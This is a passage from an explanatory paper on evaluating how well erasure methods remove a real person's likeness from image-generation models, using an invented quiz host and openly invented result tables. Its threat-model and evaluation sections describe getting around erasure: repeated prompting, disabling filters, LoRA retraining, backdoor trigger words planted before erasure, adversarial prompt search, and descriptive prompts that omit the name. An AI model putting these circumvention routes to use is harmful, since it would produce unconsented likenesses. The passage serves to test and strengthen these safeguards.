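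*CopyJudge* (2025) and *AMCR* (2025) test generated pictures against copyright's standard of "substantial similarity". Both compare a generated picture with a protected one and report infringement if the similarity exceeds a threshold. This method is harder to apply to the right of publicity, because no single reference picture contains everything that could identify Aldecott.

### Three criteria

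The three criteria below for testing erasure are new. No court or statute sets them out, but each is based on standards that courts or legislatures have used. They are ordered from narrow to broad, and an image that fails one also fails every broader one.

An image fails the *realistic replica* criterion if it looks like a photograph and viewers can tell from the figure's own features that it shows the target person. This follows California's 2024 digital-replica laws and the NO FAKES bill. According to *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), Denmark proposed something similar in 2025 for realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance and voice. Judges who know what the target looks like answer two questions, "Who is this?" and "Does it look like a photograph?" The tester should not ask whether the image *is* a photograph, since California's definition does not require viewers to be fooled.

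The *recognisable likeness* criterion drops the requirement of realism. A drawing, cartoon or robot fails if the same kind of viewers can tell who it is from the figure itself, meaning the face, hair, build, posture and any marks on the skin. The criterion is based on state laws that protect a person's likeness or portrait, which courts have considered extending to a drawn pitcher and to animatronic bar customers. To remove other clues, the tester paints the clothes, glasses frames, props and background grey, and shows this version to people who have not seen the original. Excluding the costume follows *White*, where a wig and gown did not turn a robot into a likeness. Other courts might be less strict about costume, since the judges in *Newcombe* looked at a pitcher still in his uniform.

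The *evocation* criterion applies to the whole image. An image fails if viewers name the target for any reason, including costume, objects, setting or legible words such as a catchphrase. The criterion is based on Goodwin's rule, *Motschenbacher* and *Carson*. A legible name also counts, although strictly that is use of the name, not evocation. The viewers need to know the target's public work, since someone who has only seen Aldecott's passport photograph could not connect him with a bell.

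The wording of the question matters most for evocation, because Alarcón and Kozinski objected that reminding people of someone does not identify that person. The tester can first ask "Whom, if anyone, does this picture refer to?" and then "Does it remind you of anyone?" Only the first answer decides whether the image fails. If many more people name Aldecott in answer to the second, the result depends on which side of that dispute a court takes, and the tester should publish both figures.

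The case law sets no threshold for any of the criteria, and neither does the law on intimate images. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, found that guidance in England and Wales and the United States does not specify how similar an image must be to a person, which features count, or whether software must reach the same decisions as a human investigator. A tester therefore has to choose what share of viewers must recognize the person for an image to count as identifiable, and publish that figure before anyone looks at the images.

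### Four pictures of a quiz host

Suppose the erased model produces four pictures and the tester has set the threshold at half the viewers. For each picture, 50 people who know *The Ninth Bell* see the whole image and another 50 see the version with everything but the figure painted grey. The tester also runs a face detector trained on photographs of Aldecott. All the results are invented.

| Picture | Detector returns his name | Looks like a photograph (of 50) | Named from the figure alone (of 50) | Named from the whole image (of 50) | Criteria failed |
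|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldecott's face on a man in a grey jumper at a bus stop, in photographic style | Yes | 46 | 47 | 48 | Replica, likeness, evocation |
| An ink caricature of his face on blank paper | No | 0 | 39 | 40 | Likeness, evocation |
| A man with a different face in the mustard suit and white glasses, ringing the bell on the blue stage, in photographic style | No | 45 | 2 | 37 | Evocation |
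| A chrome robot in a mustard suit holding a brass handbell, in front of a plain wall | No | 12 | 0 | 21 | None |

The usual test finds one failure, in the bus stop image. Not every criterion should require realism, since 39 people recognize the face in the caricature at once. The caricature's legal status is less certain than its recognizability, because Goodwin did not decide when a caricature becomes a likeness under California's statute.

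The picture of the stranger on the stage matters most for erasure, because it is what Pham and colleagues' method would aim to produce. It is as realistic as the bus stop picture, but the person it shows isn't Aldecott. It easily passes both of the narrower criteria, yet 37 of 50 people still think it refers to him. Kozinski would say that they recognised the programme. Some of the other 13 may have recognised it too, but assumed that it had a new presenter.

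The robot passes only because the tester set the threshold at a half. Twenty-one people out of 50 is 42%, so it would have failed at a quarter. It also lacks the stage, which on Kozinski's view of *White* is the clue that identifies the person. It might well have failed at either threshold if it had been shown on Aldecott's stage.

### Choosing the people

The test must include only people whom the unerased model can depict. For *EMMA*, the researchers picked 300 names at random from the GIPHY detector's list and dropped those whom Stable Diffusion could not depict reliably. They then chose 50 of the rest, balancing gender and ethnicity. A list that suits one model may be useless for another. When Alper and colleagues compared four models on one actress, two SDXL models produced faces fairly close to hers (similarity above 0.37), while two Flux models produced generic faces (below 0.07).

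The check should use the same prompts as the test itself. In *EMMA*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nothing erased scored 96.0% for "erasing" celebrities on short descriptions, because the detector found the right person in only 4% of the images. After erasure with MACE, the score was 97.9%, which is high but less than two points above the score with nothing erased.

Testers should also repeat the check for each criterion. *EMMA* and *MACE* both kept only people whose faces the model could draw. That filter discards the people an evocation test needs most, those whose faces the model gets wrong but whose costumes and surroundings it gets right.

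Detectors are trained on famous faces, so the usual test leaves out nearly everyone else. To avoid this, Alper and colleagues grouped people by the logarithm of their Wikipedia page views and sampled evenly across the groups. Hoag and colleagues instead graded fame within a region, separating Eastern from Western countries. Across all their categories, recognisable content appeared 1.7 times as often for the more popular subjects. Regional fame also matters when choosing viewers, because a panel in Ohio may fail to recognise even a perfect portrait of a Korean television star, and the failure would be wrongly counted as successful erasure.

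The sample should also include equal numbers of men and women and a fair spread of ethnic groups, and the tester should report results for each group. Sampling from Wikipedia does not ensure this balance. Of the 1,269 people in Alper and colleagues' set, 938 are White and 757 are men. Their face-matching software also matched human judgments less closely for Asian and Black people than for White people.

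Famous people are recognised by different things. A newsreader may be known by face alone, while Aldecott is known by his face, suit, bell and stage. A musician who always performs in a mask has no public face, so only the evocation criterion is likely to detect a leak. Actors are known partly by their characters, so *RealEra* (2024) pairs each celebrity with well-known character names or honorary titles. Before testing, the tester has to decide whether a viewer who answers with the character's name, or with "the man from *The Ninth Bell*", has named the person. Such an answer should probably count for Aldecott, who is the show's only presenter, but probably not for an actor whose character several people have played.

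The test also needs people other than the target, including some who look like him. *EMMA* used ChatGPT to list the five people most similar to each target. After erasure with ESD, an early method, the detector still recognised 78.1% of images of randomly chosen celebrities but only 68.6% of those of similar ones, even though the original model had drawn the similar ones slightly better. Look-alikes also show how readily viewers say "Aldecott" when they see any man of his age and build. For evocation, the equivalent control is another quiz host in a bright suit.

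Other controls should share part or all of the target's name. When Lu, Wang and colleagues erased Bill Clinton, they kept Bill Murray to see whether the damage spread through the shared first name. Made-up names that resemble the target's, such as Alper and colleagues' "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster, give a baseline for how often viewers see the target in an invented face. People with exactly the same name are harder to handle, and Alper and colleagues did not account for them. If a botanist is also called Perrin Aldecott, an erasure that acts on the name may remove her too.

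### Deciding whom the erasure must withstand

The same erased model can pass or fail depending on who is using it, so the tester has to specify in advance what the user wants, what access they have and how many attempts they may make. This specification is called a threat model.

An ordinary user types everyday requests and keeps one of the first few images. This user may not have anyone in mind. Yarkoni and colleagues, for example, got pictures of real T-shirt models by using shoppers' phrases. Someone could publish such a picture believing that the person is invented, and that mistake would be no defence under California's common law. The useful test result for this type of user is the leakage rate.

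A determined user knows whom they want, rewrites the prompt again and again, and needs only one good picture. If a fraction *p* of images identify the target, and the images are independent of one another, the chance of getting at least one in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a leakage rate of 1%, a user who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of at least one leak. An erasure that would satisfy most ordinary users therefore offers little protection against a determined one, and a claim that a model resists determined users is hard to interpret unless it states the number of attempts.

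Someone who holds the weights can switch off any filters, search for inputs by algorithm and train the model further. If the test is meant to find out what the erasure left behind, its rules should forbid this attacker to use any pictures of the target. Mai and colleagues describe add-on files that people can train on a few photographs with consumer hardware, and cite a count of 35,000 on public platforms that could make non-consensual images of individuals. An attacker who trains such a file on photographs of Aldecott will be able to generate his likeness with almost any model, including one that never learned him.

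The attacker may also tamper with the model before the erasure. Braun and colleagues trained models to draw a chosen celebrity in response to an unrelated trigger word, then applied six erasure methods. In the worst case, the trigger still produced the celebrity in about 82% of images. A developer who erases Aldecott from a model that a stranger uploaded should therefore state whether the test assumes nobody had tampered with the model beforehand.

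## How the erasure methods under test work on a person

An erasure method changes how a model responds to certain inputs, usually a person's name and perhaps sentences containing it. Leaks are most likely from other inputs, so a tester who knows the method can predict where to look. Three prompts illustrate this: "Perrin Aldecott", "Perrin Aldecott ringing a brass bell on a blue stage", and "a quiz host in a mustard suit ringing a brass bell on a blue stage".

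In the formulas below, Φ is the frozen original network and Φ′ is the copy that the method edits. As before, *z_t* is the noisy latent and ∅ is the empty prompt.

### Training away from the name

Gandikota and colleagues introduced ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) in 2023, and most later methods build on it or compare themselves with it. It needs no photographs of Aldecott, because the original model supplies the training signal. At each training step, the program starts from random noise and runs the sampler part of the way towards a picture of "Perrin Aldecott". The frozen network then makes two noise predictions for this half-finished latent, one with his name and one with the empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which his name pulls the picture, and ESD trains the edited network to go the other way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial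 Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, write the target as

$$\text{target} = \Phi(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\left[\Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}}) - \Phi(z_t, \varnothing)\right]$$

where η is a positive number that sets the strength. Training then makes this error small:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \Phi'(z_t, c_{\text{name}}) - \text{target}\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original model predicts 2 for the empty prompt and 5 for the person's name. With η = 1, the target is 2 − 3 = −1, as far below 2 as the original prediction was above it. Guidance then magnifies the reversal. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model uses 2 + 3 × 3 = 11, while the edited one uses 2 − 3 × 3 = −7 if its prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed.

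The target doesn't specify what should appear in Aldecott's place. Lu and colleagues, who developed MACE, found that fewer images contained a face after ESD had erased many celebrities. Shi, Zhang and Shan got random scenery when they prompted an ESD model with an erased name (*Anonymization Prompt Learning for Facial Privacy-Preserving Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). Scenery doesn't identify anyone, so ESD can score very well on prompts that contain only the name.

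ESD has several versions that train different layers. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters. ESD-u changes the other layers, which process every picture whatever the prompt says. ESD-u is therefore more likely to affect a description that never names Aldecott. But in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Patel, Fang and colleagues, 2026), it also did more damage to the model's images of other celebrities than ESD-x did.

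### Replacing the person with "a man"

Concept ablation, also from 2023 and described by Kumari, Zhang and colleagues in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, does specify what should appear in place of the erased concept. The developer chooses a broader concept, called the anchor, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. For Aldecott, the anchor could be "a man".

ChatGPT first writes 200 prompts containing the anchor, for example "a man waiting for a bus", and the original model generates 1,000 images from them. The program then swaps "a man" for "Perrin Aldecott" in each prompt, adds noise to the image, and trains the network to make the same prediction for both wordings:

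$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert \Phi'(z_t, c_{\text{man}}) - \Phi'(z_t, c_{\text{name}})\rVert\,\right]$$

The weight *w_t* depends on the step. The program treats the first prediction as fixed, so training moves the prediction for the name towards the one for "a man". Ordinary training on the unaltered prompts also helps keep the prediction for "a man" from changing. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

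Kumari and colleagues tested the method on characters, art styles and memorised pictures, but not on the likenesses of people. The closest case is a picture that Stable Diffusion had memorised under the name of a real person, Ann Graham Lotz. The original model produced a near-copy in 26.5% of images and the edited model in none. The edited model had therefore stopped copying that picture, but the test didn't measure whether viewers would still recognise her in the new images.

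The researchers also reported that after they erased Van Gogh, the name-free prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting. They could fix this by erasing that phrase too, but only because they had found it. A developer who used this fix for Aldecott would have to erase *The Ninth Bell*, then the suit and the bell, and then whatever else a tester thought of.

The small misspelling "Van Gough" also brought the style back when the researchers had trained only the text embedding, but not when they had trained the cross-attention layers.

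### Calculating new attention weights

UCE (Unified Concept Editing) makes the same kind of substitution without any training. It edits the two cross-attention matrices that produce keys and values. If *W* is one of these matrices and *W′* its replacement, the objective, as Pham and colleagues give it, is

$$\min_{W'} \sum_{e} \lVert W'c_e - W c_a\rVert^2 + \sum_{p} \lVert W'c_p - W c_p\rVert^2$$

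The first sum asks that each erased name *c_e* should get the key or value that its anchor *c_a* used to have. The second asks that every phrase *c_p* on a list of things to keep should retain its own. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W' = W\left(\sum_e c_a c_e^{\top} + \sum_p c_p c_p^{\top}\right)\left(\sum_e c_e c_e^{\top} + \sum_p c_p c_p^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

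On FLUX, a newer family of models, the calculation took 12 seconds for Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*.

A simplified case shows how far the edit spreads beyond the name. Let the developer erase one name with embedding *e*, of length 1, and let the phrases to keep cover all directions evenly, so that their sum is λ times the identity matrix. For any other embedding *x*, the solution then reduces to

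$$W'x = Wx + \frac{e \cdot x}{1+\lambda}\,W(a - e)$$

where *a* is the embedding of "a man". Every word moves in the direction from Aldecott to "a man", by an amount proportional to its overlap with his name, *e · x*. A misspelling with an overlap of 0.96, like the two spellings of an actress's name in Verma and colleagues' study, moves 96% as far as the name itself. A word with an overlap of 0.1 moves a tenth as far.

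Real lists of phrases don't cover all directions evenly, so the true amounts will differ. But the edit is a fixed calculation on embeddings, so a developer can work out how much it moves "a quiz host in a mustard suit" before generating any pictures.

### Erasing a hundred people with small adapters

Editing only the name leaves the erasure incomplete, because the text encoder mixes information between words. In "Perrin Aldecott ringing a brass bell", the embeddings of "ringing" and of the marker that ends the prompt also contain some information about him. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" with the end marker's embedding, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

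MACE (2024) therefore starts with the words around the name. It uses a least-squares edit like UCE's to give "ringing" the key it would have if the sentence were about a man in general. This step leaves the name's own key unchanged.

Next, MACE trains an adapter called a LoRA for each person. A LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one, so there are far fewer numbers to train. The original model draws eight pictures of Aldecott, and a segmentation program marks where he is in each. Fifty training steps then reduce the attention scores that link those regions to his name. The training concentrates on the later, less noisy steps of generation, when a vague outline that could be anybody becomes a particular face. Leaving the early steps alone protects other people who share part of his name. A final least-squares calculation merges all the adapters into one set of weights.

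The adapters account for most of the erasure. When Lu and colleagues used only the edit to the surrounding words on their 100 celebrities, the face detector still recognised 67.8% of the images, compared with 4.3% for the full method. They tested synonyms mainly on objects, because celebrities have fewer agreed synonyms. The 4.3% therefore doesn't measure how often "the host of *The Ninth Bell*" would still produce images of Aldecott.

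### Training against attacks

AdvUnlearn, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, alternates between attacking the model and repairing it. The attack looks for an altered prompt *c\** that makes the edited network predict what the original network predicted for the erased name:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \Phi'(z_t, c') - \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}})\rVert^2\,\right]$$

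The search may change only a limited number of the prompt's tokens (the words or word fragments that the text encoder reads). The repair step then applies ESD to *c\** instead of the name, and the cycle repeats.

The basic version cut the success rate of an optimised attack on a nudity erasure from 73% to 43%, but it visibly degraded ordinary pictures. Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in the model's predictions on a set of 243 ordinary prompts, and trained the text encoder instead of the image network. Attack success fell to 21%, and ordinary pictures recovered most of their quality. The trained text encoder also worked in other diffusion models.

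None of their tests involved people. The search stays close to the starting text, which is an important restriction when the erased concept is a person. It should find odd spellings and stray characters that make the model generate Aldecott again, but it is unlikely to find a sentence about a suit and a bell.

A later method, CPE (Concept Pinpoint Eraser), also trains against learned attacks, and its developers did test it on celebrities. The small gates it adds to the attention layers should act on the target and leave other text alone. The more selective the gates are, the less likely they are to act on a description of Aldecott.

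### Steering while the model runs

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is drawing. The simplest is a negative prompt, which puts Aldecott's name where the guidance formula normally has the empty prompt:

$$\tilde{\Phi}(z_t, c) = \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}}) + \alpha\left[\Phi(z_t, c) - \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}})\right]$$

With α above 1, each step moves the picture towards the user's request *c* and away from Aldecott, even when the request doesn't mention him. If someone describes a quiz host and the model starts to draw Aldecott's face, the bracket contains less of that face, because both predictions share it. This type of steering should therefore be more likely to work on descriptions than edits to the name are. That fits the result for *SHIFT*, which also suppressed Snoopy under aliases.

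SAFREE, another method that needs no training, moves the prompt's embeddings away from directions linked to the unwanted concept. Patel and colleagues tested it on two DreamShaper models, variants of Stable Diffusion that generate an image in four steps instead of fifty or more. Recognition of Brad Pitt fell from 57.8% to 9.4% on one model and from 62.5% to 4.7% on the other. ESD, concept ablation and UCE reduced it to zero on both. An operator can add new phrases to a run-time method such as SAFREE within minutes, but people who download the model can switch the method off, just as they can switch off a filter.

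### Methods made for people

Aldecott has a face, an age, a build and a way of dressing, and a developer may want to change only some of these. Shi and colleagues wanted a request for a named person to produce a natural picture of someone else with similar features, because they thought a completely different appearance would misrepresent the person and annoy users.

Their Anonymization Prompt is a set of ten trained vectors that the operator puts in front of every prompt. The model itself stays frozen. For each training person, ChatGPT writes a description that gives sex, ethnicity or nationality, occupation and prominent features. The vectors then learn to make the name behave like this target:

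$$\Phi(z_t, c_{\text{desc}}) + \eta\left[\Phi(z_t, c_{\text{desc}}) - \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{name}})\right]$$

The first term pushes toward somebody who fits the description, and the second pushes away from the named person. Training the vectors on ordinary web captions makes them have no effect when the prompt doesn't specify a person.

Shi and colleagues trained the vectors on 100 public figures and tested them on 100 others, using the prompt "A close-up portrait of" followed by the name. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the vectors reduced the average face-embedding similarity to the real person from 0.30 to 0.04 for the people outside the training set. Converted for the larger SDXL, the same vectors reduced it from 0.27 to 0.08. The method therefore protects people nobody has listed for erasure, which ESD and UCE can't do. When the researchers first taught the model a new face from photographs, similarity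 fell only from 0.53 to 0.43.

The descriptions are a problem for evocation. The one for Steve Jobs includes "black turtleneck, round glasses, short, grey hair", and the one for Albert Einstein includes a bushy moustache and unkempt hair. A similar description of Aldecott might read "a male quiz host, white-framed glasses, mustard-yellow suit". The method would then train the model to respond to his name with an image of a stranger dressed like him. It may also fail the likeness criterion, which covers hair and build as well as the face. Shi and colleagues say that their descriptions alone almost never produce the named person, but they report no test of this. The face-recognition network used for their other results may not detect a resemblance that a viewer would see in Einstein's hair.

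CePU, the method that Patel and colleagues propose, learns from pairs of pictures. The model first draws Aldecott. The program adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture and has the model remove it again with a prompt for somebody else, which changes the person but keeps the layout. Training then teaches the model to prefer the second picture when the prompt contains Aldecott's name. In simplified form, the loss for each pair is

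$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta\left[\Delta(x^{+}) - \Delta(x^{-})\right]\right)$$

Here *x⁺* is the picture of the other man, *x⁻* is the picture of Aldecott, and Δ is the edited model's error on a picture minus the original model's error on the same picture. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the edited model stays to the original. The loss falls as the edited model gets better at drawing the other man and worse at drawing Aldecott.

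Earlier preference methods based Δ on the error in predicting noise. That works poorly on models that generate a picture in only a few steps, because those models learn to jump almost directly to the finished picture. CePU instead compares the finished pictures that the model predicts from two neighbouring noise levels. On one DreamShaper model, recognition fell from 60.9% to 0% for Angelina Jolie and from 57.8% to 0% for Brad Pitt. On the other, it fell from 79.7% to 18.8% for Jolie and from 62.5% to 7.8% for Pitt. These percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each is probably based on 64 images.

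Patel and colleagues consider it a success that their edited pictures keep the background, lighting and pose. If the first picture shows Aldecott in his suit on the blue stage, the second may well show another man in the same suit on the same stage. The developer could choose different pairs, in which the preferred picture also lacks the suit and the stage, but nobody appears to have tried this for a person.

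Unlearn in Context, by Pham and colleagues, adds its matched sentences to the training of existing methods. A language model writes the contexts. With UCE, substituting the embedding of a whole sentence such as "Perrin Aldecott waving" would also erase "waving", so the researchers instead mix a tiny amount of related phrases, such as "an actor", into the embedding of the name.

Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion and generated 2,000 images from prompts at eight levels of complexity. A vision-language model rated how closely the images resembled the targets, from 0 to 100. The matched sentences lowered the score from 11.8 to 5.5 for ESD and from 29.5 to 13.5 for ACE, a more recent fine-tuning method. The embedding mixture lowered UCE's score from 4.5 to 2.8. These prompts are a harder test than "a photo of" and a name because they vary what the celebrity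 is doing, but the training still starts from the name.

### What changes in FLUX and other flow models

Newer open models such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 predict a velocity at each step instead of noise. The velocity is the direction and speed at which the latent should move from noise towards a picture. These models also use transformers in place of the older U-Nets. ESD can be applied to these models if velocities replace the noise predictions in its formula. UCE depends more on the structure of the network. Grebe and colleagues ran it on FLUX but left it out of their test on Stable Diffusion 3, where adapting it isn't straightforward.

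Their own method, GEM, uses two distances. Let *v* be the original model's velocity and *v′* the edited model's:

$$d_{+} = \lVert v'(c_{\text{name}}) - v(c_{\text{man}})\rVert, \qquad d_{-} = \lVert v'(c_{\text{name}}) - v(c_{\text{name}})\rVert$$

$$L = \max(0,\; d_{+} - \eta\, d_{-})$$

The loss pulls the model's response to Aldecott's name towards its response to "a man" and pushes it away from the original response. With η = 1, the loss reaches zero as soon as the edited velocity is at least as close to the velocity for "a man" as to the original velocity for Aldecott's name. Training can therefore stop when the response has moved only halfway, and an attacker might be able to use what remains of the original. Grebe and colleagues did not test GEM against deliberate circumvention.

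To erase a person, GEM trains only on the first five steps of generation, the opposite of MACE. Early steps settle the layout of a picture, so GEM may be more likely than MACE to change the setting associated with a name as well as the face. This is at most a tendency, because the edited weights act at every step in both methods.

Grebe and colleagues erased Albert Einstein and Angela Merkel separately from FLUX.1 [dev] and generated 100 images of each. Before erasure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, recognised each person in all 100 images. Afterwards it recognised Einstein in one image and Merkel in none. ESD did equally well, and with UCE the judge recognised neither person. These methods now differ little on prompts containing the name. The main difference was how well the model could still depict other politicians, and GEM did best on that.

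### When the input is a face

Arc2Face generates portraits from a face instead of a name. A face-recognition network called ArcFace turns a photograph into 512 numbers, which replace one word in a fixed prompt. The user can't type anything, so a developer who wants to erase Aldecott has to erase a region in the space of faces.

Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues, in *PIU*, adapt ESD to this model. Pushing the picture towards the empty prompt works badly, because in Arc2Face even the empty prompt gives some generic person. They push it towards another person's face instead, again called the anchor:

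$$\text{target} = \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}}) - \eta\left[\Phi(z_t, c_{\text{target}}) - \Phi(z_t, c_{\text{anchor}})\right]$$

The researchers chose an anchor with a similarity of about 0.2 to the target, because an anchor that is too similar leaves almost nothing for training to change and one that is too different distorts the faces. They also train on random mixtures of the target's embeddings so that the erasure covers new photographs of the same person. A second loss preserves other people's faces.

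PIU was tested on 50 people, one at a time. The portraits' average similarity to the erased person fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while for other people it fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. But 0.31 is not obviously low, since Shi and colleagues described portraits from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, which averaged 0.30 in their tests, as highly accurate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because PIU compares each portrait with an average of several photographs, which tends to raise the score. Still, showing that a portrait at 0.31 is unrecognisable would require human viewers.

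The anchor in PIU is the average face embedding of another person in the dataset. The edited model may therefore draw someone who looks like that person instead of Aldecott, without that person's consent. A developer could avoid this by using an invented face as the anchor. Arc2Face also needs a different threat model from the one for text prompts. It should allow the attacker to use pictures of the target, because supplying a photograph is the normal way to request a person.

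### Which criteria each method could meet

The following table shows which of the three criteria the methods could meet on Aldecott. These are predictions based on how the methods work, not test results. Arc2Face is left out because it generates only faces and takes no text input.

| Method | "Perrin Aldecott" | His name with the bell and stage | The description without his name |
|---|---|---|---|
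| ESD, concept ablation, UCE, MACE, AdvUnlearn, CPE, Unlearn in Context, GEM | Replica, likeness, evocation | Replica, likeness | None reliably |
| Run-time steering | Replica, likeness, evocation | Replica, likeness | Perhaps replica and likeness |
| CePU | Replica, likeness | Replica, likeness | None reliably |
| Anonymization Prompt | Replica, perhaps likeness | Replica, perhaps likeness | None reliably |

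A prompt containing only the person's name is the easiest case. If erasure has made the name mean "a man", the suit, the bell and the stage disappear along with the face, because the prompt doesn't mention them. The blunter methods therefore do well here. CePU and the Anonymization Prompt may do worse because they are designed to keep more of the original picture.

If the user adds the bell and the stage to the prompt, a model edited with a good erasure method will still draw them, and viewers may think of Aldecott whoever is holding the bell. Even his face can reappear if the prompt describes him without naming him. Yang and colleagues' descriptions often produced matching faces in unedited models, and there is no evident reason why an edit tied to the name would break the link between the description and the face. The edit will partly affect the description if the text encoder places it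 near the name, so the table entry is "none reliably" rather than "none".

A developer could try to meet the evocation criterion by erasing the description too. But the clues identify Aldecott in combination, as Goodwin said of the clues to White, and other people still need to draw mustard suits, brass bells and blue stages. UCE gives each word's embedding a new key and value separately, so if it changes "bell" enough to hide Aldecott, it will probably change bells in everyone's pictures. To erase only the combination, a method would have to train on whole sentences and whole pictures, and include the suit, the bell and the stage separately among the things to keep.

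## Testing with prompts that describe the person without naming them

A name-free prompt describes the target person in ordinary language without naming them. Most erasure methods act on the name, so these prompts are an obvious way for an ordinary user to generate Aldecott's likeness again. Adding detail to a prompt that still contains the name doesn't test this. Pham and colleagues added companions and activities, and Grebe and colleagues put celebrities' names into a range of portrait templates, but in both cases the edit could still act on the name.

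### Writing the prompts

The tester begins by listing everything that could tell someone who the person is. For Aldecott, with a few more invented details, the list might look like this:

| Kind of cue | Aldecott |
|---|---|
| Face | Long and narrow, with a gap between the front teeth |
| Hair | Silver, combed straight back |
| Dress | Mustard-yellow suit, white-framed glasses |
| Role | Television quiz host |
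| Setting | Blue six-sided stage |
| Companions | Scorekeeper in a red gown |
| Objects | Brass handbell |
| Phrases | "Let it ring", the title *The Ninth Bell* |

The tester should ask people who watch the show what they remember, and also look for words that often appear in the same captions as his name. He and colleagues used captions this way for cartoon characters, and it worked well.

Some name-free prompts are aliases and others are descriptions. "The host of *The Ninth Bell*" is an alias. It picks out Aldecott as exactly as his name does but gives no hint of what he looks like, so if the erased model responds with a man in a mustard suit, the suit came from the model. "A man in a mustard suit with a brass bell" is a description, and there the user supplied the suit. Aliases are therefore better for finding out what the model has kept, while descriptions show what a user can get out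 of it. The tester should report the two separately. (Other rewordings include translations, which the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark covers, and strings found by algorithmic search.)

Each cue should appear alone and in combination with others, in several wordings. The tester should choose the wordings before running the erased model, because someone who has seen the results may be tempted to keep only the wordings that gave the expected result.

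People who know the show then read the prompts, without pictures, and answer "Who is this, if anyone?" *EMMA* used an easier check. Four native English speakers read 94 descriptions of people, objects and other concepts, and chose each answer from five options, which were the target, two similar concepts and two random ones. They chose correctly for 93% of the celebrity descriptions. But guessing alone would give 20%, and seeing a name on a list can help readers recognize someone they would never have thought of themselves.

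Readers can also recognise someone from facts that no picture can show, such as twenty years in the same job, so a prompt can pass this check and still give the model nothing to draw. Prompts that readers don't connect with anyone can also return real people, as Yarkoni and colleagues' shopping phrases did. The tester should keep such prompts but report them separately.

### A small factorial design

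A factorial design tests every combination of a few cues. In this example, every prompt describes a television quiz host, and the three cues are the suit, the bell and the stage. Including or omitting each cue gives eight prompts. The original model, the erased model and a control model trained without any pictures of Aldecott each generate 100 images per prompt. The table shows how many of the 100 images viewers identify as him. All the numbers are invented.

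| Cues in the prompt | Original model | Erased model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Suit | 22 | 9 | 2 |
| Bell | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Stage | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Suit and bell | 41 | 18 | 7 |
| Suit and stage | 48 | 21 | 9 |
| Bell and stage | 30 | 14 | 8 |
| Suit, bell and stage | 71 | 38 | 20 |

The effect of a cue is the average number of identifications per 100 images for the four prompts that include it, minus the average for the four that don't. For the erased model, the suit adds 15 identifications (21.5 − 6.5), the stage adds 11.5 and the bell adds 9.5.

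The cues also produce more identifications together than the sum of their separate effects. With no cues there is 1 identification, and the suit alone adds 8, the stage 5 and the bell 4. Added together, these would give 18 identifications for the full description, but it gives 38. This fits Goodwin's claim that clues work in combination. A tester who tried only single cues would have reported a leakage rate of at most 9%.

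The design can also help assess Kozinski's objection that the set identified Vanna White and the figure hardly mattered. In this example, the stage without the suit or bell gives only 6 identifications, so the objection would be weak. Real results could easily support it, especially for someone whose studio is more famous than their clothes.

Testing every combination of the eight kinds of cue would take 256 prompts, because each added cue doubles the number. Testing each cue alone, every pair, the full description, and the full description with each cue left out in turn would take only 45.

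### What EMMA found

*EMMA* covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of offensive content. It has five levels of prompt. The first two contain the name, either alone or with another word attached to the front, as in "confidentPerrinAldecott". The third uses synonyms and nicknames, but the researchers left it out for celebrities because they thought proper names lacked synonyms, so there was no separate test of aliases for people. The last two levels are short and long descriptions.

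ChatGPT wrote five descriptions of each length for every concept. For celebrities, it was told to write one vivid sentence about the person's distinctive traits, career highlights or cultural impact, and then a more detailed version. Such instructions tend to produce biography. The published long description of one comedian is mostly about his jokes and conversation, which a model can hardly draw. It also includes his first name, so not every prompt at this level was name-free.

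The researchers generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier for each category to look for the target. They reported the share of images without the target. The table instead gives the percentage of images in which the classifier found it, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the four methods applied to that model.

| Model | Celebrity: name | Celebrity: short description | Celebrity: long description | Object: name | Object: short description | Object: long description |
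|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.7 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 94.3 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| Concept ablation | 29.0 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 83.5 | 74.3 | 78.8 |
| ESD | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 10.3 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| UCE | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| MACE | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

Descriptions brought erased objects back. After MACE, 1.4% of objects came back when prompts used their names and 29.5% when prompts used long descriptions. Logos and art styles came back less often. After MACE, art styles appeared in 3.6% of images when prompts named them and 11.6% when prompts described them briefly. Offensive content was the hardest to erase, and long descriptions still produced it in 34.5% of images after MACE.

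Celebrities look much safer, but only because the unedited model hardly ever drew them from these descriptions either, as the researchers themselves point out.

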